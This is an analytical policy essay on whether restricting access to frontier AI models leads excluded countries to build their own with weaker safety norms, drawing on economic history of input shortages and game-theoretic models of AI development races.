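# Does Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models Lead Others to Build Their Own With Weaker Safety Norms?

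## The claim and how to test it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and both the companies and their governments restrict who can use some of them. Some models are sold almost everywhere, some only in certain countries, and some only to a short list of partners, while others are used only inside the company. An access restriction is any company or government rule that keeps some people from using or possessing a model. An excluded actor is a state, company or research group denied access by such a rule.

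Critics argue that these restrictions backfire because a country that cannot use the best models will build its own, outside the testing, shared standards and official oversight that make AI safer. Defenders reply that few excluded countries can build anything comparable, and that a delay is worthwhile even if some eventually do. Much of the disagreement is about what excluded countries would have done without the restrictions.

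### What companies and governments withhold

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests to the developer's machines, which run the model and return only its answers. The developer sets the rules, can watch for abuse and can close accounts.

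The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses that control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the developer of such a model cannot monitor it for dangerous uses, whereas a closed provider can, at least in theory. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open release, acknowledges the same loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes an intermediate position, tiers of release with a risk assessment used to set how open each model should be.

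Keeping a model's weights secret is the mildest restriction in use. Customers abroad can still use the model, but only as long as the supplier allows it. Country bans go further, because the developer refuses API accounts from particular countries and may also refuse firms elsewhere whose owners are based there. Some users evade these bans, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complains in *2028* (2026) that Chinese laboratories do so by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts.

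Partner-only release is narrower still. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could patch their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages.

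Governments also affect who can use a model and when. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, it relaxed the order two weeks later to let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. An executive order, also issued in June, set up a voluntary preview in which US officials see certain models before anyone else. RUSI objects that the threshold for inclusion is classified.

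A Chinese draft catalogue would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but exempts API access. Foreign customers could therefore still pay to use such a model without getting a copy of it.

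Companies also reserve some of their models for their own staff. If outsiders don't know that such a model exists, it can hardly lead them to build a rival.

Fear of misuse, fear of theft and the wish to keep a national lead motivate all these rules, and each motive sets a different standard of success. A restriction against misuse may need to last only until defenders have patched the flaws the model can find. A restriction against theft has to cover more than the weights, because a rival with only API access can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). A restriction that protects a national lead has to last as long as the rivalry does.

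### The case that restriction backfires

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, published in the online law and security journal Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that American limits on chip sales may have eroded the lead they were meant to protect. They reason that China, cut off from the best chips, had to develop its own low-cost technology, which it then released for anyone to use. They add that every government that sees access to American AI disappear overnight learns to treat dependence on it as a risk.

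Their most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice. Chinese open-weight models received less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages do not have quite the same base, but the rise is clearly large. It is evidence that the models are popular, but it does not show that exclusion produced them, since good, cheap models would have attracted users anyway.

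Other critics put more weight on how long the damage lasts. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Jamison (2026) says that "export restrictions can work, for a while," but that they reward anyone who offers an alternative, and the alternatives tend to stay after the restriction ends. Jamison thinks AI makes this worse because a model with more users gets more feedback and attracts more complementary software. Jamison still accepts denying access where a capability has clear military uses or the buyer is an adversarial government.

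Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) doubts that restricting access gains much time. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and infers that an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive within a year. It argues that the money and attention devoted to keeping people out would do more good if used to repair vulnerable software, but grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

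Most of this concerns customers who switch suppliers. The Stimson Center expects worried countries to turn to Chinese models, and Jamison expects demand to move to competitors. Building a model from scratch comes up mainly as something China has already done. Safety comes up even less, and the Stimson Center comes closest to discussing it when it mentions foreign closed models beyond the reach of US oversight. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue nearly the opposite of the claim about weaker safety norms. They point out that China requires a security assessment and an official filing before any public-facing service launches, and that more than 700 models had completed that filing by the end of 2025.

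The clearer evidence that excluded developers are less careful comes from Anthropic, which defends restriction. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The popular claim thus combines the critics' premise that restriction leads others to build their own models with the defenders' premise that those developers are less careful. Few people who hold either premise have argued for both.

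### The case for restriction

Anthropic is the most explicit defender of restriction. It contends that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, so that a model released in America in 2028 would have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use that time to set rules. Anthropic also disagrees directly with the critics about safety, arguing that when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them prudently, and governments hesitate to regulate. If that is right, a restriction that keeps the laggard well behind makes the leader safer, and any assessment of the harms of restriction has to include this benefit.

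Anthropic answers the charge of backlash by pointing out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the American controls. It also denies that Chinese ingenuity has made up for the shortage of chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict, and its account of 2028 is only a scenario, but neither affects the point about dates.

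Both camps use the same trend as evidence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, and says it shrank from 12–14 months while Washington kept tightening controls. Anthropic says the gap is at least several months, and blames smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation for how small it is. The trend could mean that the controls failed or even helped China, or that nobody has yet enforced them properly, and it cannot show which on its own. Just Security published a middle position in August 2026, arguing that controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads.

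The defence also holds that most excluded actors cannot build their own frontier models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, reports that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in those two countries. The Tony Blair Institute gives a similar figure for data centres and concludes that most states will never be able to build or sustain frontier infrastructure alone. The United States Studies Centre judges the cost prohibitive for Australia, an ally that the June order shut out, and recommends bargaining over access instead.

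Governments are trying to build their own AI anyway. The index in CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) has grown from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries. More countries now train models from scratch, which CNAS says they do because they fear losing their foreign suppliers. CNAS says these models make up about 40 per cent of all model projects, but its own counts, 21 out of roughly 63, come to about a third.

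All of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. This gives the critics some support, since fear of exclusion does seem to lead others to build their own models. It gives the defenders rather more support on whether those models rival the ones that were withheld.

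### Two links and five responses

The claim has two parts. The first is that restricting an actor's access to frontier models leads it to train a capable model of its own. The second is that this independent development leads to weaker safety norms. If either part is false, so is the claim as its proponents state it.

Each link also depends on what the actor would have done with access. Let *p₁* be the chance that an actor builds when shut out and *p₀* the chance that it builds with full access. The restriction is responsible only for the difference, *p₁ − p₀*. If a state has an 80 per cent chance of building when excluded and a 70 per cent chance with full access, the restriction adds ten percentage points, and the rest reflects the state's own ambitions. The second link needs the same subtraction, because a developer that neglects safety outside the institutions might also have neglected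 it inside them.

Building is also only one of five things that an excluded actor can do.

- It can go without, and make do with older or weaker tools.
- It can get round the ban through false accounts, intermediaries abroad or distillation.
- It can switch supplier. An essay in The Korea Times (2026) recommends that governments prepare for this in advance, since cutting off one model loses much of its force against users who can move to another.
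- It can download an open-weight model and adapt it to local languages and needs.
- It can train a model from scratch.

Only training a model from scratch is fully independent development. Distillation comes close because it gives developers their own weights, but they still depend on the model they copied. Even a model trained from scratch can depend on foreign hardware. Initial training of A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, took about 73 days on more than a thousand NVIDIA chips, which are American designs.

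Published arguments often fail to distinguish between these responses. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the national models of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to support their warning that American unreliability drives countries to alternatives. Both are adaptations of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both also predate the June order. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index writing as consensusdrift, dates the Singaporean project to late 2023 and the Emirati model to September 2025. By the same author's count, 17 of the 40 government model projects that disclosed their method started from scratch, 19 adapted open weights and 4 did both.

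Adaptation depends on someone continuing to publish model weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that by July 2026 both Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. If the supply shrinks, more of those denied access to frontier models will have to choose between going without and building their own.

Restricting access can also weaken safety without leading anyone to build a new model. If a firm loses its API account and downloads an open-weight model, it leaves a service whose operator could watch for misuse and starts running a model whose safeguards it can remove. This harm comes from switching to an existing model, so a government could not reduce it by discouraging foreign AI programmes.

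### What counts as a safety norm

Safety norms are first of all practices: testing for dangerous abilities, safeguarding against misuse, publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents, and allowing outside evaluation. Some of these practices produce documents that anyone can count, as in the figure of 3 laboratories out of 13, but such counts can miss developers that test without publishing. Researchers can also examine the model itself by sending it harmful requests and recording how many it refuses. This measures the safeguards directly but reveals little about how the developer protects the model's weights or handles accidents.

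People who worry about builders "outside the institutions" are usually also thinking about membership. A developer may be subject to a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires risk assessment and incident reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models, or it may let a government institute test its models before release. Membership is easy to observe from laws, signatures and lists of members, but it is a weaker guide to conduct, since a developer can be careful or careless whether or not it is a member.

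Countries also have more than one set of institutions they can join. The Atlantic Council notes that 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2026. And a restriction can damage institutions directly, with no foreign builder involved. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States asked laboratories to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute, whose job is to test them.

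The evidence on the second link so far concerns motives more than conduct. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, finds that governments pursuing AI sovereignty worry about dependence and market concentration, and seldom about catastrophic cross-border risks. A state with those priorities may well spend little on testing for such risks, but it may have had the same priorities while it was still a customer.

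### Five questions for every case

Few AI cases are old enough to judge, so the evidence must also come from earlier denials of other technologies. William Reinsch, a former US under secretary of commerce for export administration, lists several in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, including communications satellites and encryption. In his view, strict American controls in these cases pushed buyers towards other suppliers and other countries towards developing alternatives. Such a list can mislead, because people remember the denials that produced a rival and forget those that did not. Asking the same questions about each case partly corrects for this.

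1. What did the supplier withhold? A buyer who may use a technology but not own it has less reason to build than one who gets nothing.
2. What was the excluded actor already doing? A programme with a budget and staff before the restriction began is poor evidence that the restriction caused it, though the restriction may have speeded it up.
3. What did it build, and how fast? The answer has to say which of the five responses the actor chose, and how far the result fell short of the thing withheld.
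4. How safe was the result beside the work of a comparable developer that nobody excluded? The leader is the wrong comparison, since it usually has more money and more experience. For a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights, a Western company of similar size that also publishes them is a fairer match.
5. What else could explain the result? Prestige, commercial strategy and domestic politics can all produce a national programme or a careless one. When Washington allowed some advanced chips back into China, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying them, which suggests a wish for self-reliance that renewed access did not remove.

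## When being cut off makes it worth building your own

Economists have studied how losing an input affects invention since the 1930s. Their work is relevant to the first link, from exclusion to independent development, but less directly than critics of restriction tend to assume.

### What a shortage does to invention

*The Theory of Wages* (Hicks, 1932) argues that when a trade union wins higher pay for one class of workers, their labour becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, so employers have a reason to use less of it and more of something else. Unions had some idea of this. In the engineering trades, where methods changed quickly, Hicks found them more anxious to restrict automatic machines than to control wages. Economists trace the idea of induced innovation to the same book. The idea is that a change in relative prices also steers inventors towards methods that save whatever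 has become more expensive. On this view, a country that loses a foreign input uses it more sparingly and then invents ways to need less of it.

Scarcity of an input raises the price of goods made with it, so inventions that help to make those goods become more valuable. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls this the price effect and adds an opposing market-size effect. An invention earns more if many people can use it, which favours plentiful inputs.

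The cotton trade shows how the two interact. In the version of Acemoglu's model that Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, applied to British mills, the value of a new machine design is proportional to

P^(1/α) × Z

where P is the price of the cloth that the machine helps to make, Z is the quantity of raw cotton that suits the machine, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose a war cuts off most American cotton. For machines that suit American cotton, Z falls, which makes a new design less valuable, but P rises because the cloth is scarce, which makes it more valuable.

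Which change is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the market-size effect is larger and inventors turn to the input that is still plentiful, while if it is below 1, the price effect is larger and they work on the scarce one. If it is above 2, invention raises demand for the plentiful input so much that its relative price rises even though there is more of it.

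Applied to AI, the model implies that a country with a good open-weight alternative will work on improving and adapting it, while a country with only poor alternatives will try to get more out of whatever frontier access it still has. The model does not cover whether a country would train its own frontier AI model, because it takes the supply of each input as given. That separate decision depends on the cost of building one and how likely the country is to lose access.

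### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Let V be the value of frontier capability to a country, c the price of access and p the chance that the supplier cuts the country off. (This p is not the chance of building, for which p₁ and p₀ stood earlier.) Building a model costs F and delivers a share q of V. A country that has not built one can fall back, after a cut-off, on a substitute that delivers a share r of V at price m. It should build if

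qV − F > (1 − p)(V − c) + p(rV − m)

The left side is what the country gains from its own model. The right side is what it can expect from relying on the supplier, averaged over the cases where access lasts and where it ends.

If V = 100, c = 10, F = 40 and q = 0.8, the country's own model is worth 80 − 40 = 40 and secure access is worth 90. Without any substitute, a cut-off leaves the country with nothing, so relying on the supplier is worth 90(1 − p). This drops below 40 when p exceeds about 0.56, and above that point the country does better to build its own model.

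Now suppose there is an open-weight model with r = 0.7 and m = 5. After a cut-off the country still gets 70 − 5 = 65, so relying on the supplier is worth 90 − 25p. Even if the cut-off is certain, relying is worth 65 and building is worth 40, so the country never does better by building its own model.

A government has to forecast the chance of a cut-off and act on that forecast years before it learns whether it was right. Fear of a cut-off can therefore lead a country to build its own model even if its supplier never cuts it off. A restriction on one country can also affect others, if they conclude that they might be next. CNAS sees this kind of fear behind government models trained from scratch.

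Open weights matter because they reduce the loss from a cut-off, from 90 to 25 in the example. Even if a cut-off were certain, building would be worthwhile only if the substitute were much worse, delivering less than 45 per cent of V.

The size of the country matters too. If V is 400 and everything else stays the same, the threshold without a substitute falls from 0.56 to 0.28. With the open-weight model, building becomes worthwhile, but only when p is above about 0.96. If V is below 50, the country's own model is worth less than it costs, and no threat of exclusion makes it a good investment. This fits the defenders' point that most excluded countries will never build a frontier model, though it also suggests that the exceptions will be large countries.

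The rule leaves out some motives for building. A government may want a national model for prestige, or because its armed forces will not depend on a foreign company, and either motive could outweigh everything in the calculation. The rule also assumes that a country either builds or buys, but it can do both, keeping its own model as a hedge while access lasts. Without a substitute, the hedge adds 80 if the cut-off comes and nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost of 40 once p exceeds 0.5, a slightly lower threshold than before. With the open-weight fallback, it adds only 15 in a cut-off and is never worth the cost. Finally, the rule covers a single decision, while a country that builds one model may learn to build the next one better or more cheaply.

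### Adapting a substitute and replacing the original

The American Civil War gives an unusually clean test of the theory, because Britain could not grow cotton and few people there had foreseen a shortage on this scale. In 1860 the American South supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 per cent. War broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. Indian cotton was available, but its quality was poor. The fibres were short, the seeds clung to them, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. The saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut up Indian fibres.

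In a 2015 study in Econometrica, Hanlon compared British patents for 22 kinds of preparing and spinning machinery between 1855 and 1876. Three of these dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: gins, carding machines that removed dirt, and machines that loosened and beat the compressed fibre. Before the war they accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents. During the war their share rose above 15 per cent, and patenting in them roughly tripled relative to the other 19 kinds. Patents for weaving and finishing, where the type of raw cotton mattered less, did not rise.

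The inventions also reached the mills. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that sold no gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. By Hanlon's rough estimate, mills wasted 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. Prices moved as the theory predicts for close substitutes. India's share of British cotton imports reached 74 per cent in 1862, yet the price of Indian cotton relative to American began to recover that October and soon returned to its pre-war level. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which came in quantities too small to attract much invention, stayed cheap relative to American cotton as long as they were relatively plentiful.

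Hanlon acknowledges that some of the progress may have come from firms getting better with practice at making unfamiliar machines, rather than from deliberately redirecting research. Expectations probably mattered too. In August 1862 The Economist wrote that Southern cotton might be scarcer and more expensive "perhaps for ever," and a manufacturer who believed this had more reason to invest than one who expected the war to end soon.

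The cotton shortage led to better ways of using the substitute. The nearest equivalent in AI is adapting an open-weight model to local needs. Some growers tried to recreate the lost input by planting American varieties in India, but they succeeded in only a few areas. The shortage is therefore good evidence that exclusion redirects invention, but it gives rather weak support to the claim that exclusion leads people to reproduce what they have lost.

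French cotton spinners did reproduce it. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, France tried to close the ports of continental Europe to British goods. Smugglers got around the blockade, but their routes were longer and more expensive, and smuggling was easier through southern Europe than through the north. Northern France therefore lost most of the advantage of being closest to British suppliers, while access in the south changed much less.

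Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used ship movements recorded in a London shipping newspaper to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the wars. The average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. Across 88 departments, mechanised spinning capacity grew most between 1803 and 1812 where the route had lengthened most. On average, a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in route length gained more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as much as the typical department had in 1812. Across the empire, the number of spindles, which twist the thread, rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, showed no such pattern.

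The effect outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that protection gave a department in 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. This supports Jamison's argument that alternatives tend to remain after a restriction ends. It also suggests that the decision rule understates the case for building where experience matters, because it counts only a single period.

The French result supports only limited conclusions. France imposed the blockade on itself, so it resembled a tariff more than a foreign supplier's refusal to sell. The study compares regions, so it shows where spinning grew but not how much France as a whole would have built in peacetime. Tariffs also protected French spinners after 1815, although Juhász points to rising exports as a sign that some had become competitive. In the 2018 published version, the benefit to industrial value added per person lasts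 into the second half of the nineteenth century but no further.

More than forty years after the blockade, France had a large cotton industry of its own, but it had not caught up with Britain's. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a post on an economic history blog, quotes figures for the late 1850s that put output per worker in French cotton spinning at about 40 per cent of the British level, or roughly Britain's level in 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more than British, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

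Juhász doubts that the lesson carries over easily to the present. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász notes that multinational firms can now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so a country may be able to reach the frontier faster than France could. Whether a country can do so in AI depends partly on whether restrictions cover people and chips as well as models.

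### Access to the product and access to the technique

Long before the blockade, Britain had restricted French access to its spinning technology but not to its yarn. Until 1843 it prohibited the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, while its merchants sold as much yarn abroad as they could. The French government sent industrial spies, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidised the machines they sold. Private firms recruited British engineers. Yet in 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies and Britain 18,000. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

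Juhász says the industry started slowly because the French lacked the practical knowledge that comes from working with the machines and could not compete with British yarn. It expanded once British yarn, as well as the machinery, became hard to get.

Keeping a model's weights secret while selling API access resembles the older British policy, and a country ban is closer to the blockade. If the comparison holds, keeping weights secret should lead to much less independent development than banning use. But the comparison rests on one industry, and France also went through a revolution in those decades.

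Access to the technique itself may have the opposite effect, as Moser and Voena (2012) found in *Compulsory Licensing* for American chemistry after the First World War. They considered it plausible that cheap access to foreign inventions would discourage American firms from developing alternatives, but also that it would let them start production, learn from it and invent more. The United States had confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from Germany and other enemy countries, and between 1919 and 1926 it licensed 727 of them to American firms.

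Moser and Voena divided nearly 130,000 organic chemistry patents, granted between 1875 and 1939, into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. After the war, American inventors gained about 0.15 more patents a year in each of those 336 fields than in the others, an increase of 20 to 25 per cent. Tariffs and better scientific education helped American chemists in all the fields, so they cannot easily explain the difference. French inventors, who could not get the licences, made no comparable gain.

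American firms chose which patents to license and may have chosen promising fields, which could have made the effect look larger than it was. But when Moser and Voena adjusted for this, their estimates suggested that the firms' choices had, if anything, made the effect look smaller, perhaps because firms sought licences where American chemistry was weakest.

The full benefit took eight or nine years to arrive. Patents don't include everything a manufacturer needs to know, and the German company BASF had left critical details of its ammonia process out of its application. American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from a confiscated patent. Firms seem to have learned mostly by producing. Patents licensed to the chemical company Du Pont had about four times as much effect there as those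 licensed to other firms.

This result complicates the claim that exclusion leads others to build. It suggests that cutting a country off from the underlying knowledge can make it less able to build, whatever the effect on its motive. The result is still compatible with the French case, because British yarn competed with the output of French mills, whereas German patents helped American manufacturers produce their own goods. The effect of exclusion depends on whether the foreign supplier provides a finished product or the means of making it.

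The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open-weight models in 2024. Its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* observes that foreign developers may use American open models instead of spending the time and money to build their own. Companies could then put the savings into products and marketing, and governments could put them into training people or into other technologies. The NTIA treats this as a danger if the country using the models is a rival and as an advantage if it is an ally or a developing partner, because a country that relies on American models has less reason to create its own model industry.

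At the time of the report, the NTIA considered many American open models more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere. Judging by the OpenRouter figures, much of the demand has since moved to Chinese open-weight models. An excluded country's incentive to build its own model is the same whichever country publishes the weights, but the country that publishes them gains the influence that comes with supplying them.

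But developers can also study an open model to learn how to train one. In the decision rule, publishing weights raises r, which makes building less attractive, and lowers F, which makes it more attractive. In the earlier example, F would have to fall from 40 to below 15 before building was worthwhile, even if a cut-off were certain. Published weights alone seem unlikely to lower it that much, since they do not supply chips or training data. For a country starting with little, the better fallback probably matters more than the reduction in F.

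Countries that already have capable laboratories are in a different position. CNAS told the NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model family, to train their own models, which performed about as well. The NTIA concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to such countries' AI development overall.

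## Whether more developers means less safety

If exclusion does lead a country to train its own frontier model, the effect on AI safety depends partly on how careful the new developer is and partly on how other developers respond. Game theorists have studied both factors with models of technology races, in which a developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

### Safety and the size of the lead

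*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams build nothing, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

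A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the lead of the most capable team over the second. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

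(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If the lead is 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

More teams usually means a smaller lead. If *n* points fall at random on a line of length µ, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the lead is the piece between the top two points. The average lead is therefore µ/(*n* + 1). Averaging the leader's risk over all possible leads gives a disaster probability of

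1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

as long as µ is no larger than *e*. If µ is larger, some leads are wide enough for complete safety, and the formula gains a further term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Working both results out from the distribution of leads gives the same formulas that Armstrong and colleagues print. With µ = 1, they produce these figures:

| Teams | Average lead | Disaster probability, e = 1 | Disaster probability, e = 0.5 |
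|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |

The percentages are so high because, at µ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the whole difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams. If skill counts for more, say µ = 5 with an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 10 per cent with two teams and 22 per cent with five. Risk rises with the number of teams in every row, which is the usual basis for saying that more developers means less safety.

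### Adding a developer or slowing one down

An access restriction can raise or lower the leader's safety, depending on how it changes the leader's lead over the second-place team. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If the restriction prompts an excluded country to enter at 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.2. If it instead holds the second team back to 0.5, the lead grows to 0.4 and safety rises to 0.8. If it does both, safety still falls to 0.2, because the newcomer takes second place and the old rival's capability no longer affects the lead.

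Whether a new team raises or lowers overall safety therefore depends on how capable it is. A country that enters at 0.4 doesn't change the leader's safety, because the leader responds only to the team directly behind it. The averages in the table don't show this because they assume that new teams are as likely to be excellent as the old ones. Most of the government-backed AI models that CNAS counted are far behind the frontier, so in this theoretical model they would not change the leader's behaviour.

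A restriction aimed at a country that already has the second-best laboratories doesn't add a team either. It can only widen the lead, or narrow it if those laboratories respond by speeding up. This is the formal version of Anthropic's argument that developers rush when their rivals are level with them.

Enmity matters as much as the lead, and a restriction may affect it too. A team receives a payoff of 1 − *e* when another team wins. A country that can buy the winner's product presumably loses less than one that expects to be shut out, so a lasting ban could raise *e*. If *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the lead stays at 0.3, the leader's safety drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and the lead would have to grow by half to make up for it. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss access to finished models, but they list shared technology and joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

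Adding a developer also differs from splitting up existing ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. A country that builds its own AI model because of a ban would add its own money and engineers, so the pool would not be fixed.

### What developers know about one another

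The results so far assume that every team knows how capable the others are. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect of adding teams can reverse. Weak teams then take the most risks, because they suspect they are behind. Adding teams makes all of them less careful, but also makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. With µ = 1, where precautions set a team back relatively more, extra teams raise the risk from 56 to 72 per cent.

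Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. They concluded that information can be a hazard. This depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the contest between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

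1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a score advantage of 0.1, the chance is 52 per cent when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. The original model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little, so both states are more careful. Public knowledge then tends to help, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. It does harm mainly in decisive races, where two states that learn they are level both drop their precautions. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition once *m* exceeded about 6. At that value, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

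*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar contest, in which a country can accept a moratorium or race at a safety level of 0.85. If two countries are evenly matched and one races while the other pauses, the racing country's chance of winning rises from 50 to 54 per cent when uncertainty (the paper's σ) is 1, and to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1. A country therefore has much more reason to accept the same loss of safety when uncertainty is low.

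Secrecy also makes cooperation harder when developers can respond to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, considered two firms that could slow down together and assumed that each sees the other's new internal capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is for either to trust the other to slow down. Rivals at least know about a model released only to partners, such as Mythos Preview. A model kept for a company's own staff may not lead outsiders to build a copy, but it could make restraint among the leading companies harder to sustain.

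### A laggard that takes more risks

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that loses the race can't hurt anyone. In practice, a developer a year behind the frontier may release a dangerous system or have an accident while testing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this by letting the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. In the version of their model where neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, giving both states' precautions equal weight cuts the safety each chooses by 45 per cent, so long as neither is at the maximum. This happens because each state still gives up speed for every precaution it takes but gets only part of the benefit. A newcomer can therefore make the race more dangerous even if it never comes near the lead.

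In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked whether the danger is greater while a laggard is behind or once it has caught up. In their model, two states learn about a technology by chance over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, losing reduces a state's payoff by *e*, and winning leaves it unchanged.

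A developer that lags behind has less room to be careful, because it must work at the limit of its knowledge to match what the leader can do fairly safely. If enmity between the two is high and the laggard's cruder system has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard deploys it despite the danger, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Helping such a laggard catch up reduces the risk, because it could then get the same performance from a system it understands.

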